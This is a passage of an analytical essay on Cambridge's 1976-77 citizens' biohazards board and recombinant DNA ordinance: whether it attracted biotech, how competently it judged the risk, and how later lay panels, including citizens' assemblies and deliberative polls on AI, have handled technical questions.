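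By 2024 about ninety communities in Greater Boston had such rules, Scheffler reports. Few of the later ones were adopted out of fear. In the 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, offered towns a model ordinance that closely resembled Cambridge's. From 2009 it rated towns from bronze to platinum on how ready they were for laboratories, and a Cambridge-style ordinance was the clearest way to earn platinum. Itemlive's opinion article *Proposed biosafety ordinance would improve economic opportunity in Lynn* (2022) gives the platinum rating as one reason for the city to adopt an ordinance.

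The spread is therefore good evidence that companies find these rules useful, or at least easy to comply with, but weaker evidence that the rules make anyone safer. Neer told Cambridge Day that the rules were probably a nuisance but "turned out to be pretty easy to follow".

### Did the rules attract the industry?

Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the country's most restrictive biosafety ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment and "anchored the industry" in Cambridge. Scheffler makes a similar argument and explains how the ordinance helped. A biotechnology company needed a laboratory, which could cost four times as much as ordinary office space. Venture investors wanted to pay for scientists, not buildings, so the company had to borrow from a bank. Banks disliked lending to firms with no products and worried that local protests would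 delay or stop construction. A city permit reduced that worry. Lenders and landlords asked the CBC for proof that a company had been through the city's process.

The best evidence that Cambridge's settled rules appealed to companies comes from Biogen and Genetics Institute. Biogen noted in internal papers that Cambridge's rules were stricter than elsewhere but that "the battle […] has been fought", while the surrounding communities were uncertain. Genetics Institute, founded by Mark Ptashne, first chose a building in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules. Two hundred residents turned out for a meeting about it, and the city would not issue a permit. The company then went to Boston, which also had no rules, and met hundreds of worried residents in the Mission Hill neighbourhood. It opened a laboratory there but moved to Cambridge in 1982.

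These cases show that having no rules could hurt a company more than having strict ones, but they are weaker evidence that the rules attracted companies. Genetics Institute tried two cities without rules before it tried Cambridge, and it left Boston partly because the site had no room for manufacturing. One of Biogen's investors had warned against Cambridge because of the biohazards committee. Biogen's scientific advisers put being near MIT or Harvard first, and said this "for all intents and purposes, requires a Cambridge location". Biogen's president liked knowing what the rules were, but a month after the 1981 ordinance passed, he told The Christian Science Monitor that he hoped the NIH guidelines would loosen and Cambridge's rules with them.

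California is the obvious problem for the theory. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid places where the public might demand regulation, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, for a similar reason. The Bay Area still became a leading centre of the industry, so strict local rules were clearly not necessary for a cluster to form, though they may have helped in a region where residents were already organised and suspicious.

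Several other causes could explain the growth in Cambridge. Lipson and Chalfen, who between them had run the city's oversight for years, wrote in *Local recombinant DNA ordinance* (2000) that Harvard and MIT drew many of the laboratories and that others grew directly out of their faculties. Cambridge also had empty land where the NASA headquarters was supposed to go, and a 1980 state law limiting property taxes gave cities a strong reason to welcome commercial buildings. Developers contributed too. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) describes how Clem became the largest developer of biotechnology property east of the Mississippi by concentrating on land in the city. He appears to be the councillor who scolded the CBC in 1977 for never meeting. In 1985 he was landlord to Repligen, which needed a working laboratory by 23 January 1986, and the CBC scheduled the final inspection for 21 January.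 A slower committee could have made the company miss its deadline, so even on Scheffler's account the benefit depended on prompt officials as well as clear rules.

Lipson also claims that the system has improved public trust. In *Local Public Health and Biosafety in the Life Sciences sector* (2023), he says that recent disputes over laboratories in Cambridge have been entirely about nuisance and housing, while fear drives the debates in outlying towns. A 2023 petition to restrict new laboratories fits his account, since its main complaint was that they outcompete housing, according to the Kendall Square Association (2023), a business group that opposed it. But Lipson runs the system he is praising. Cambridge residents have also lived beside these laboratories for forty years without a known disaster, which might have calmed them under almost any rules.

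Feldman and Lowe describe their work as an interpretative history, and Scheffler's is also a history. Neither can separate these causes by looking at one city. The ninety or so communities with local rules would make a better test, because they adopted the rules at different times and Massachusetts has 351 municipalities, leaving many others for comparison. A researcher could count the laboratories in each town before and after it passed an ordinance and compare the change with that in towns without one, matched by distance from Harvard and MIT. If, to use invented figures, towns with rules went from two laboratories to eight on average and towns without them went from two to six, the rules could account for about two of the six new laboratories.

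Even this comparison could mislead, because towns often considered an ordinance only after a company had approached them, in which case the laboratory caused the rules. Software companies would be a useful check because they also want to be near MIT and face the same rents and taxes, but don't need biosafety permits. If biotechnology grew faster than software in a town only after the ordinance passed, that would be decent evidence for the theory. Bank records would test the mechanism more directly by showing whether laboratories in towns with rules got construction loans sooner or at lower interest rates.

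## Did the board judge the risk competently?

The board's competence depends on whether its members understood the evidence, whether their decision was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1976, and whether later research supported it. These questions can have different answers, because a panel can understand every argument and still choose foolishly, or choose sensibly and turn out wrong because of something nobody could have known. Biotechnology companies came to like Cambridge's rules, and the research has caused no known epidemic, but both could be true even if the board had judged the risk badly.

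### Did the members understand the evidence?

Nobody tested the members' knowledge of microbiology, and some of their discussions were private, so the best clues to their competence are what they recommended and what the scientists thought of them.

The board's handling of uncertainty is one sign that it judged the risk competently. At the June hearing, Vellucci had asked whether there was "zero risk of danger". The scientists answered in probabilities, which Cambridge Day says laypeople did not receive well. The board did not demand zero risk but, according to Park and Thacher, it also rejected assurances from Harvard and NIH scientists that the guidelines gave more than adequate protection against events they called almost inconceivable. People who had misunderstood the argument would probably have either demanded zero risk or accepted the assurances.

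David Clem, the councillor who later developed laboratory buildings, raised a cleverer objection at the same hearing. According to Leber, he told Mark Ptashne, the biologist behind Harvard's laboratory, that his position was contradictory. Ptashne wanted to do the experiments because he did not know how the genes of higher organisms worked, yet he claimed to know enough to rule out a danger. The objection works against anyone who says that the gene itself is harmless, but a biologist can know that a bacterium is too weak to live in the gut without knowing what its new gene does.

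The board's rule that P3 work must use a weakened EK2 host fits this distinction well, because it protects people whatever the gene does. But the rule is only moderate evidence that the members saw the point themselves, since their chairman, Daniel Hayes, said they took their extra conditions from other groups' reports.

Rae Goodell, a communication researcher who helped MIT document the controversy, was more doubtful. According to Leber, she argued in 1979 that Cambridge had often used citizens' committees before, but that this one, unlike the others, lacked the technical expertise to assess its subject. Leber repeats the criticism and mentions that the members included a nurse, a social worker and a nun, but he leaves out the specialist in infectious diseases, who probably knew more about gut infections than many of the molecular biologists who testified. Still, the criticism has some merit,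 because none of the members could have checked how a laboratory had measured the survival of a weakened strain. They had to rely on NIH to certify the strain.

The scientists' praise is useful evidence of the board's competence because they disagreed about the research. George Wald opposed it and Matthew Meselson supported it, so they cannot both have been praising the board for reaching the right answer. Wald told Dalton that the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself", and Singer also praised how the members had handled the technical issues.

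As a group, the members very probably understood the main arguments. It is much less clear that all eight did, and none of the praise shows how much the others relied on the doctor.

### Was the decision reasonable in 1976?

Nobody in 1976 could say how likely an outbreak was, but a sensible choice did not require a precise figure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outbreak would do $1 billion of damage and that the research was worth $50 million. Suppose also that the EK2 rule would cost $1 million in delays and remove 90 percent of the risk. If *q* is the chance of an outbreak under the NIH guidelines alone, the expected costs in millions of dollars are

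- NIH guidelines alone: 1,000 × *q*
- NIH guidelines plus the EK2 rule: 1 + 100 × *q*
- a ban: 50

| Chance of an outbreak (*q*) | NIH guidelines alone | With the EK2 rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 million | $1.01 million | $50 million |
| 1% | $10 million | $2 million | $50 million |
| 60% | $600 million | $61 million | $50 million |

The EK2 rule has the lowest expected loss whenever *q* lies between about 0.1 percent and 49 percent. A member could be very unsure of the danger and still be confident that *q* fell in that range. A supporter of the research might have put *q* below 0.1 percent, and might have been right, but the few hundred experiments done by then could not have proved it.

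The answer is more sensitive to how bad an outbreak would be. If an outbreak did $100 billion of damage, as a worldwide epidemic might, the EK2 rule would be best only if the chance of an accident were between about 0.001 and 0.5 percent. Above that, a ban would be best. Someone who thought an accident unlikely could therefore still have wanted a ban because they thought the worst case would be more damaging, and the board had no data that could prove them wrong.

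The board's choice was also easier to reverse, because the city could relax its conditions if the research proved safe, but nobody could recall a bacterium that had spread. However, the board's charge left out the benefits of the research, so the members were missing part of the calculation. Without the $50 million in benefits, a ban gives up nothing and is always the better choice. The members must have given the research some value, or they would not have approved it.

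Some evidence from 1977 suggests that the board's caution was not unusual. Park and Thacher report that Litton Industries, a government contractor, withdrew from a contract involving a P4 laboratory in Maryland, saying it could not get liability insurance. This suggests that people with money at stake were no surer about the risks than the board was, though it does not show that the laboratory was dangerous, since insurers often refuse risks they cannot measure.

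The rule that laboratory staff must have safety training looks even better. Park and Thacher point out that the NIH guidelines relied on strict microbiological technique, which few biologists had been trained in, and that molecular biologists were used to treating their bacteria as harmless. They cite a magazine account of a typical laboratory where staff reportedly often ignored the guidelines. The article came out after the ordinance, but the habits presumably predated it.

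The board did less well at reducing the uncertainty itself. Monitoring workers and keeping a national registry would detect harm after it had happened. Deliberately testing whether bacteria could pass on dangerous DNA would have been more informative, but this needed very secure laboratories, and the city's ceiling kept the most hazardous work out of Cambridge. The ceiling was defensible for a crowded city, but it left Cambridge relying on other places to find out whether its fears were justified.

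The rhetoric scholar Waddell, who found that appeals to emotion and character drove the board's decision, distinguishes reasonable decisions from strictly rational ones. Roughly, a strictly rational decision follows from the facts by technical argument alone, while a reasonable one also draws on the feelings and values of the people who must live with it, and on their judgements of character.

The table shows why some of this was unavoidable, since no experiment could determine how much an outbreak matters compared with a new drug. If a frightening story changed what the members believed about the survival of K-12, their reasoning was flawed, but their margin for error was so wide that a moderate distortion probably would not have changed their decision.

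### Did the board just ratify the NIH rules?

Leber says the ordinance essentially followed the NIH guidelines, with some extra precautions and a local committee. He also draws on Goodell's view that the dispute was largely Harvard's internal quarrel moved to City Hall, with much the same people making the same arguments. Barbara Culliton, who covered the controversy for the journal *Science*, described it as two scientific camps "slugging it out in public". On this account, the board mainly gave lay approval to a decision that scientists had more or less made.

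The supporters of the research also had more institutional backing than its critics. The Harvard Crimson describes a public relations campaign by researchers at Harvard and MIT, and Walter Gilbert remembered setting up counters on the street and bringing council representatives to see the laboratories. Goodell found that the critics had no institution behind them, and that some biologists kept their doubts to themselves because they feared colleagues would think them left-wing "kooks". Cambridge Day says the supporters had "the more polished argument" and that the existing data was on their side. If the polish persuaded the board more than the data did, the board reached a good decision for a bad reason.

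A competent panel should mostly agree with the experts when the experts are mostly right, so the board's departures from the NIH guidelines are better evidence of whether it used its own judgement. It insisted on weaker bacteria, compulsory training, health monitoring and a public committee with the power to inspect, against the advice of scientists who thought the guidelines were already enough. It also resisted the opposite extreme, represented by the Safety for Cambridge Residents Committee, which had written to the local newspaper that an accident might be worse than one with nuclear weapons because the deaths would be slower.

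The departures were modest. Park and Thacher wanted bolder ones, but even they concluded that the board had shown that "non-experts could judge experts".

### What later research found

In June 1977, five months after the council received the board's report, about 50 scientists met for two days at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether K-12 could become dangerous. Sherwood Gorbach, a specialist in gut infections, organised the workshop, which included many more experts on infectious disease than Asilomar had. The participants mainly pooled existing knowledge about K-12, such as how briefly it lasted in people who had swallowed it. Some researchers had tried and failed to make K-12 cause disease by giving it genes from disease-causing bacteria.

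Gorbach reported to NIH that the participants unanimously agreed that adding foreign DNA in the laboratory could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. They reasoned that to start an epidemic, a bacterium must survive the stomach, cling to the gut wall, withstand the body's defences, damage the gut and pass to other people. If K-12 lacked all five abilities, and a piece of foreign DNA had a one-in-a-thousand chance of supplying any one of them, the chance of it supplying all five would be (1/1,000)⁵, or one in a million billion.

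Some participants objected that the summary overstated the agreement. They accepted that K-12 itself was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, but not that the foreign DNA would stay in K-12. A strain that already lives in people's intestines has most of the five abilities. If it picked up the plasmid, it might need only one more. Using the same invented figures, the chance of both happening would be one in a thousand multiplied by the chance of the transfer.

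The workshop therefore gave a better answer on whether the bacteria would spread than on whether the plasmid would, both questions the board had faced. Ruth Hubbard had warned the council that workers would carry the bacteria out "on their clothes, in their hair, on their skin". The Falmouth scientists gave good reasons why K-12 would not get far after that, but the plasmid still might. That possibility gives some justification for the EK2 rule, which limited how often the vector's DNA survived as well as how long the bacterium did.

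Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, and their colleagues then tested the passing on of DNA directly. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. The experiment worked in steps:

1. The researchers joined the virus's complete DNA to a plasmid and put it into a weakened strain of K-12.
2. They fed the living bacteria to some mice and injected others with them, and they also injected the purified DNA.
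3. They waited, then tested the mice for antibodies against polyoma.

This was a sensitive test because the virus multiplies, so a working copy of the viral DNA in even a few mouse cells could produce an infection detectable by antibodies. The researchers worked in a maximum-containment laboratory in Maryland and published their main results in 1979.

Bacteria that carried a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. The joined DNA was also inactive by itself, but the viral part could cause infection once the researchers cut it from the plasmid. When the researchers inserted two copies end to end, a mouse cell could recover one intact copy. Some of these preparations infected mice when injected, though far less effectively than the virus itself. The team concluded that splicing the virus into K-12 had made it enormously less dangerous.

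Experiments like this can be very informative because the doses are so large. Suppose that 100 mice each swallowed a billion bacteria and none became infected. The risk at that dose would then very probably be below 3 percent. If the risk is proportional to the dose, a worker who accidentally swallowed a million bacteria would face a risk below 0.003 percent.

Critics replied that the infections from double copies confirmed one of the original fears, that the DNA could cross from a bacterial vector into an animal. That was a fair reading, but the crossing seemed rare, and exposure to the natural virus was much worse. The more serious limitation was that the polyoma experiments tested only whether DNA could cause infection, not whether a bacterium might itself produce a toxin or a hormone, the other harm that NIH had worried about.

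By about 1978, researchers had also completed more than 250 studies involving the technique without any sign of harm. When tested against their ordinary relatives, the altered bacteria lost unless something in the environment favoured the new gene. Evidence was also growing that bacteria exchange DNA across species in nature, so the laboratory combinations were perhaps less new than people had assumed.

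These findings supported the board's main decision to reject a ban, but they mostly supported Meselson on the extra precautions. He had thought the EK2 rule was stricter than P3 work required, but he could not have shown that in 1976, when several of the studies that would have helped him did not yet exist.

### The scientists change their minds

Many scientists by then regretted raising the alarm. The open letter of 1973 had come out of a Gordon Conference, a specialist scientific meeting. According to Park and Thacher, a majority of the molecular biologists at another Gordon Conference in June 1977 stated publicly that they and others had exaggerated the hazards. Some of the people who had called for the pause in 1974 later said that their own warnings had been exaggerated, citing the clean record and the agreement among infectious-disease experts, and added that special legislation was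 now unnecessary.

Park and Thacher thought politics was behind the June statement, because the scientists were "greatly aroused" by the prospect of arbitrary government interference. The timing gives this some support. The scientists made the statement in the same month as the Falmouth workshop, well before the polyoma experiments had results, and while Congress was considering laws with heavy fines. But a political motive would not make the scientists wrong about the bacteria, and later evidence largely supported their view.

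Charles Weiner, the historian who ran MIT's collection on the controversy, objected to how some biologists described their reversal. In a 1979 lecture that Leber quotes, he said they claimed to be acting scientifically now and to have been acting politically when they voiced their concerns. He thought the public would find this "self-serving". Ptashne partly supported the biologists' version when he told Weiner that the 1973 letter was, in retrospect, "more of a political statement than anything". But a letter can be meant to show that scientists are responsible and still describe a danger that its authors can't rule out.

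The reversal doesn't count much against the board. When the board reported to the council, five months before the June statement, leading researchers were still saying that nobody could estimate the hazard. A lay panel that called the danger negligible then would have been ahead of most experts, but only by guessing. The board agreed with the experts about how uncertain the risk was, which is roughly what you would want from a lay panel.

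### What a harmless outcome can prove

Fifty years later, Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA research, in Cambridge or anywhere else. This does not prove that the board judged the risk well, because a panel that approved everything put in front of it would have had the same record.

The absence of an epidemic is weak evidence of whether the board was careful. Suppose a careful panel approves harmless research 90 percent of the time, a careless panel approves everything, and the board seemed equally likely to be either before its decision. If it then approves research that proves harmless, the probability that it was careful falls slightly, from 50 percent to about 47 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.9). The conditions the board attached to its approval are much better evidence of care.

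The safe outcome is also weak evidence that the board's conditions made research safer. Most laboratories elsewhere in the country worked without Cambridge's extra rules, and they caused no epidemic either. It is harder to tell whether the NIH guidelines prevented anything, because nearly every laboratory that got federal money had to follow some version of them.

A dangerous proposal would have tested whether the board could say no while famous scientists told it not to worry. As far as anyone knows, it never faced one. It did forbid work that required containment above P3 with an EK2 host, but NIH soon decided that much of that work was safe at lower levels.

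### The questions outside the charge

Even a competent judgment of the risk is of little help if the board was asked the wrong question. Its charge left out the social questions that Park and Thacher thought central. They thought, for example, that the promise of new medicines drew attention away from the social causes of disease, and that society might come to call inconvenient human differences genetic "defects" and try to correct them.

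Most of these are political questions, and nine people appointed by the city manager to advise on a laboratory had no particular claim to settle them. But Park and Thacher also listed dangers to evolution and to ecology, including soil life. Those are questions of risk, and evidence about K-12 in the human gut doesn't tell you much about a microbe designed to live in a field. The board's emphasis on residents' health made sense for the P3 laboratory it was reviewing, but not for everything the technique might eventually do.

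George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the fear of recombinant DNA was "overblown and under blown at the same time", because almost all of it concerned accidental release and people "completely ignored" deliberate misuse and bioterrorism. He was talking about the debate in general, but his criticism fits the board too. Most of its conditions assume that the people in the laboratory want to follow the rules. Weakened bacteria, trained staff and air locks offer hardly any protection against someone trying to make a weapon.

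The ordinance gave the city some indirect protection because it made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone, and those guidelines forbade splicing the genes for the most potent toxins. But a person planning an attack would not apply to the CBC for approval and would not need to work in Cambridge.

The Asilomar conference also overlooked biological weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Meselson, who campaigned against such weapons, was absent, and thinks his presence would have helped the participants understand the threat. Meselson took an active part in the Cambridge controversy, and would have been an ideal witness on weapons if the board had thought to ask him. Overlooking weapons seems to be the board's most serious failure in judging risk, although the criticism applies at least as strongly to Sullivan, who wrote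 the charge, and to the scientists at Asilomar.

### How Cambridge became a legend

Some members and their admirers claimed that the board had done much more than handle one laboratory sensibly. Sheldon Krimsky called the episode a "singularly important counter-example" for those who doubted that citizens could grasp a technically complex debate and reach a thoughtful decision. He later wrote in *Genetic Alchemy* that the outcome mattered less than the discovery of another way to make such decisions.

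Krimsky was a member of the board he was assessing, and Leber notes that reviewers of his book accused him of bias at the time. Even if his account is accurate, one success shows only that a group of citizens can judge such a risk competently. It doesn't show that most groups could, and half of this board's voting members had backgrounds in health care. Park and Thacher, who admired the board, thought its success depended on conditions that were "rarely achievable".

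Leber criticises the story that historians told afterwards, in which Asilomar stands for secrecy and scientists regulating themselves, while Cambridge stands for openness and public participation. He calls it a political myth, meaning a selective and idealised account of the past that gives people in the present a sense of purpose. Krimsky, Hubbard, Weiner and other scholars helped to spread it, as did the press and Science for the People. Vellucci also contributed, and admitted to Goodell that he had "played Frankenstein to the high heavens" because the reporters wanted it.

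Leber argues that Weiner's archive had an especially lasting effect because it became the main source for later histories. Weiner's team interviewed 122 people, gathered about 36,000 pages of documents and filmed the June hearing. Leber points out that the half-hour film was an edited selection centred on the exchanges between Vellucci and the scientists. A historian who relied on this material would naturally find Cambridge more important than a town where nobody was filming.

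Leber makes a good case that the episode was less novel than its admirers say. Citing another history, he adds that after NIH relaxed its guidelines, Harvard never used its new rooms for P3 work. But the board could have judged the risk well even if later writers exaggerated the episode's importance.

There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on Leber. His strongest evidence comes from Goodell, who was already calling Cambridge a legend in 1979 while working on the same MIT project, so not all of the archive's staff were making myths. Leber also contradicts himself on the scope of the moratorium, since his description of the film limits it to P3 and P4 experiments.

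Weiner's team recorded meetings as well as interviews during the controversy. If the tapes include the board's open sessions, a historian could compare the questions members asked in the autumn with their questions in December, and see whether the sharper ones came from all eight members or mainly from the doctor and Krimsky.

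## How have later lay panels done on technical questions, including AI?

In the summer of 1976, while Sullivan was recruiting residents for the Cambridge board, a task force advising President Ford was planning a "science court" in which scientists would be the judges. This was the proposal that Park and Thacher later compared unfavourably with the board. Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist, had first put the idea to Congress in 1967. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) is a participant's account. Mazur had thought of much the same procedure independently, and Kantrowitz got him onto the task force.

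### The court of scientists

*Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) describes how the court would have worked. Scientists on each side of a dispute would argue their case in public and cross-examine each other, while a neutral referee kept order. The judges would be established experts in neighbouring fields. They would list the points both sides accepted, rule on the disputed facts and suggest research where evidence was lacking, but they would not recommend a policy.

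Sullivan worried that any scientist who knew the subject had already taken a side, and choosing judges from neighbouring fields was a reasonable answer. For the K-12 dispute, the obvious judges would have been specialists in gut infections. Gorbach's workshop at Falmouth, which included many of them, later made more progress than anyone else on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic.

About 250 people attended a colloquium on the plan in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, the plan's most famous critic, eventually endorsed a trial, and by January 1977 the leaders of the major scientific societies had too. But Jimmy Carter became president that month, his White House had other priorities, and the trial never took place.

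Mazur also blames the name "science court", which a journalist coined in a snide article and which reminded people of the authorities who had silenced Galileo. Kantrowitz blamed politicians. Field quotes him as saying that presidential campaigns readily promised a science court, but elected officials did not want to limit their "flexibility to state the scientific facts as they wanted them stated".

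Full cross-examination might also have taken much longer than the Cambridge board, which finished in less than five months. Field recalls a federal hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5 or 90 percent peanuts that lasted over ten years and produced more than 7,700 pages of transcript.

A 1993 federal report issued under Vice President Al Gore raised the deeper objection that it was doubtful anyone could separate the scientific questions from the political ones. Mazur calls this a red herring, because he and Kantrowitz had since run small trials in universities and found the separation easy. In one trial, Mazur refereed a dispute over whether the fields around high-voltage power lines harmed people. Two scientists who thought they might, Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, listed their factual claims. Their opponents complained that the claims were vague and untestable, so Becker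 and Marino revised them, and the opponents generally thought the new list was much better. The two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement directly.

This is good evidence that hostile camps can agree on what the factual questions are, but weaker evidence that judges could answer them without relying on their values. Mazur stopped the exercise before any judges had heard it. Two judges could accept the same data on power lines and still disagree about whether it was strong enough to call the lines harmful, depending on whether they thought it worse to raise a false alarm or to miss a real danger. Field makes a similar point about the law, where people cannot negotiate the facts but can negotiate which side has to prove them.

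Mazur's most useful finding was that the opponents disagreed about less than they had thought, and that nobody could settle the remaining disagreements with the data available. Judges would have reported only that nobody knew, so he concluded that the court could keep the referee and do without judges. Field was less sure, because people who benefit from the status quo have little reason to bargain unless someone can rule against them. Mazur's own experience supports Field, since in every trial the side losing the political fight wanted to take part and the winning side had to be prodded. Cambridge had no such trouble because the moratorium gave Harvard and MIT a strong reason to cooperate.

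The Cambridge board likewise faced questions that nobody could settle, and someone still had to decide whether residents should bear the risk.

### Consensus conferences, juries and polls

Governments and researchers have since tried several ways of giving such decisions to laypeople. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised the Danish parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. At a typical conference, about 15 members of the public spend two weekends preparing, write their own questions and help choose the experts. They then question the experts in public for a few days and write a joint report. Citizens' juries, which the American political scientist Ned Crosby developed in the 1970s, are similar, but the organisers usually pick the members by lottery and choose the witnesses themselves.

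Letting the panel help choose its experts protects well against a one-sided list of witnesses. But neither design includes a test of what the members learned, and a report that everyone signs can hide the influence of one confident person.

Trial juries are a looser comparison because jurors can rarely gather their own evidence. Researchers who stage mock trials have generally found that jurors pay attention to the content of expert testimony, but that many misread probabilities and deliberation corrects only some of the errors. Some advocates try to exploit inexperience. Mazur quotes advice that companies with a doubtful patent should avoid an arbitrator who knows the field and take their chances with a judge who doesn't. A lay panel might therefore be wary of a side that is eager to appear before it but reluctant to face specialists.

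Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin designed, are better at measuring how people's opinions change. The organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, then repeat the survey. In the late 1990s, Texas electricity companies used these polls to ask customers how to meet future demand. The share willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from about half to more than four-fifths, and the companies later invested in wind power.

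Fishkin now directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several polls about AI. In its report on one of them, the lab counts a change of opinion only if it is statistically significant (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). It also treats unchanged opinions as informative, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is a little generous, since participants who ignored the counterarguments would also show no change.

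A before-and-after survey can't separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of the news unless a control group answers the same questions without taking part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used control groups in an October 2025 poll on Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the national sample had 202 participants and 273 people in the control group, and the Colorado sample had 52 participants and 67 people in the control group.

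These numbers limit how small an effect the lab could detect. If about half of each national group supported a rule, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

√(0.25/202 + 0.25/273) ≈ 0.046.

The two groups would therefore have to differ by about 9 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the Colorado groups by about 18. Comparing each participant's answers before and after can detect smaller differences, but then the news could again explain a change.

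None of these comparisons shows whether the new opinions are better. Even in a well-run poll, opinions can change because participants absorbed a mistake in the briefing papers.

### Choosing members by lottery

A lottery removes the discretion Sullivan had when he approached nine residents himself, but invited people can still decline. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually full figures on who declined. The center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, brought together 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland for four days in November 2025.

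The organisers sent a questionnaire to 7,000 random addresses and asked who would be willing to attend. They then drew the 40 members from the volunteers, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would roughly match the population on age, sex, education and political views.

| Group | People | University education | On the right politically (8–10 out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
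| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Willing and available | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than the other respondents. The weighted draw only partly corrected this. The share on the right rose slightly, to 8.1 percent (three people), and the share with a university education fell below that of all respondents.

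The draw could not correct for traits that the organisers did not balance, such as interest in AI. Suppose that 700 of the 7,000 people were strongly interested in AI, out of enthusiasm or worry, and 15 percent of them volunteered, while only 72 of the other 6,300 did. That would make 177 volunteers, the actual number, and 59 percent of them would come from that interested tenth of the population. The questionnaire asked how people felt about AI, so the organisers could have balanced the group on that as well.

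This matters less if the aim is a competent panel rather than a representative one. The Cambridge board was very unrepresentative, and its members' interest in public health probably helped it. But a panel that claims to speak for the public has to worry about the people who ignored the invitation letter.

### Who teaches the panel?

Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the Swiss assembly its introductory talk on AI and spoke again the next day. The other speakers the report names are two national politicians and a representative of the digital policy organisation CH++. Members then proposed long-term public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. EPFL therefore had a financial interest in the recommendations of a panel it had hosted and helped inform.

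Salathé may have been fair. In an exit survey, 39 members gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. But people new to a subject are badly placed to notice what their teacher left out. On average, members also said they had a more favourable view of AI at the end, a statistically significant change. This could be because they had learned that some of their fears were exaggerated or because a friendly AI researcher had taught them. The organisers could have tested which by running two assemblies with the same reading but different opening speakers, one an enthusiast and the other a critic.

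Members also had little time for the evidence. Four days at about seven hours each is about 28 hours, less than a third of the time the Cambridge board spent on one kind of laboratory. The assembly covered all of AI and spent its last two days choosing priorities and drafting. The organisers used small groups, trained facilitators and an exercise on equal speaking time to keep a few people from dominating, and members rated the discussion as very respectful.

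The results look rushed in at least one respect, since none of the assembly's proposals deals directly with losing control of a very capable system. In the earlier survey, 63 percent of the 734 respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or impossible to control. The assembly's preamble calls for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions alone, but the proposals cover subjects such as job losses, copyright, cybercrime and labels for human-made work. The organisers offer the proposals as a basis for further discussion, and no authority had promised to adopt them.

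### Who frames the question?

Belgium held a larger panel on AI while it chaired the Council of the European Union. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the organisers sent 16,000 invitations and drew 60 people by lot. The panel met on three weekends between February and April 2024 and gave its views on how the EU should handle AI.

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) sets out the panel's nine messages. Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, more teaching about how AI works, global agreements, and a human who stays involved in decisions. They also asked politicians to follow up their work. The panel could not change the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, because EU negotiators had already agreed its text. In a press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens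 and politics*, the Presidency acknowledged some distance between citizens' concerns and the Act.

Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the panel and are scathing about it in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. "Citizenwashing" is their term for using a panel to make a policy look as if the public had chosen it. They argue that the organisers' framing and procedures steered members towards policies that the EU already favoured and that suited big technology companies, such as public investment and partnerships with business. They do not think agreement with official policy is a problem in itself, but they worry that companies had lobbied to shape the policy that the panel then seemed to approve.

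The panel's report partly supports them. Much of it is about the money Europe needs to invest to compete. But members also wrote that a few companies had too much power over AI and these monopolies could endanger democracy. They floated a tax on robots and asked whether the current economic model was viable. A technology company would not have written that. The organisers may have influenced the panel's priorities, but they clearly did not control its conclusions.

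*CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay on gene editing in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes another way for experts to control the framing. It argues that scientists narrow the question to the risks they understand best, then treat wider objections as ignorance. Its main example is Asilomar, where scientists did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt they could not reliably assess it. Public fights over genetically modified crops later reopened that question and several others.

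This is a fair criticism of Cambridge too, since Sullivan's charge left out the social questions. But a broad charge also has a drawback, as the Swiss assembly shows. Its forty members had four days to discuss all of AI and could hardly do more than name subjects that need attention. The Cambridge board could make eight precise amendments because it had a narrow question, a specific proposal and existing rules to compare it with.

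Lay panels can stray from even a narrow question. *Let's talk AI*, by Waind, Porter and Kashef, describes three workshops that DARE UK, a British research programme, ran in late 2025 with 22 people who knew little about AI. The workshops were about AI that researchers train on sensitive data in secure facilities. According to DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* (2026), the conversation kept drifting to ChatGPT and similar products, probably because they were so prominent in the media.

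### What AI companies have asked

AI companies have focused more on how the public wants their products to behave. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on each other's suggestions online, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the most popular ones. The votes influenced a model unusually directly, but participants heard no witnesses and did not deliberate together, so the exercise is a poor test of whether laypeople can judge expert evidence.

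Meta has worked with the Stanford lab on larger exercises that do include experts. The lab describes them in *Navigating the Future of AI*, *AI Wearables* and *People Shaping AI*.

| Subject | Participants | Companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| How AI chatbots should behave | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Meta |
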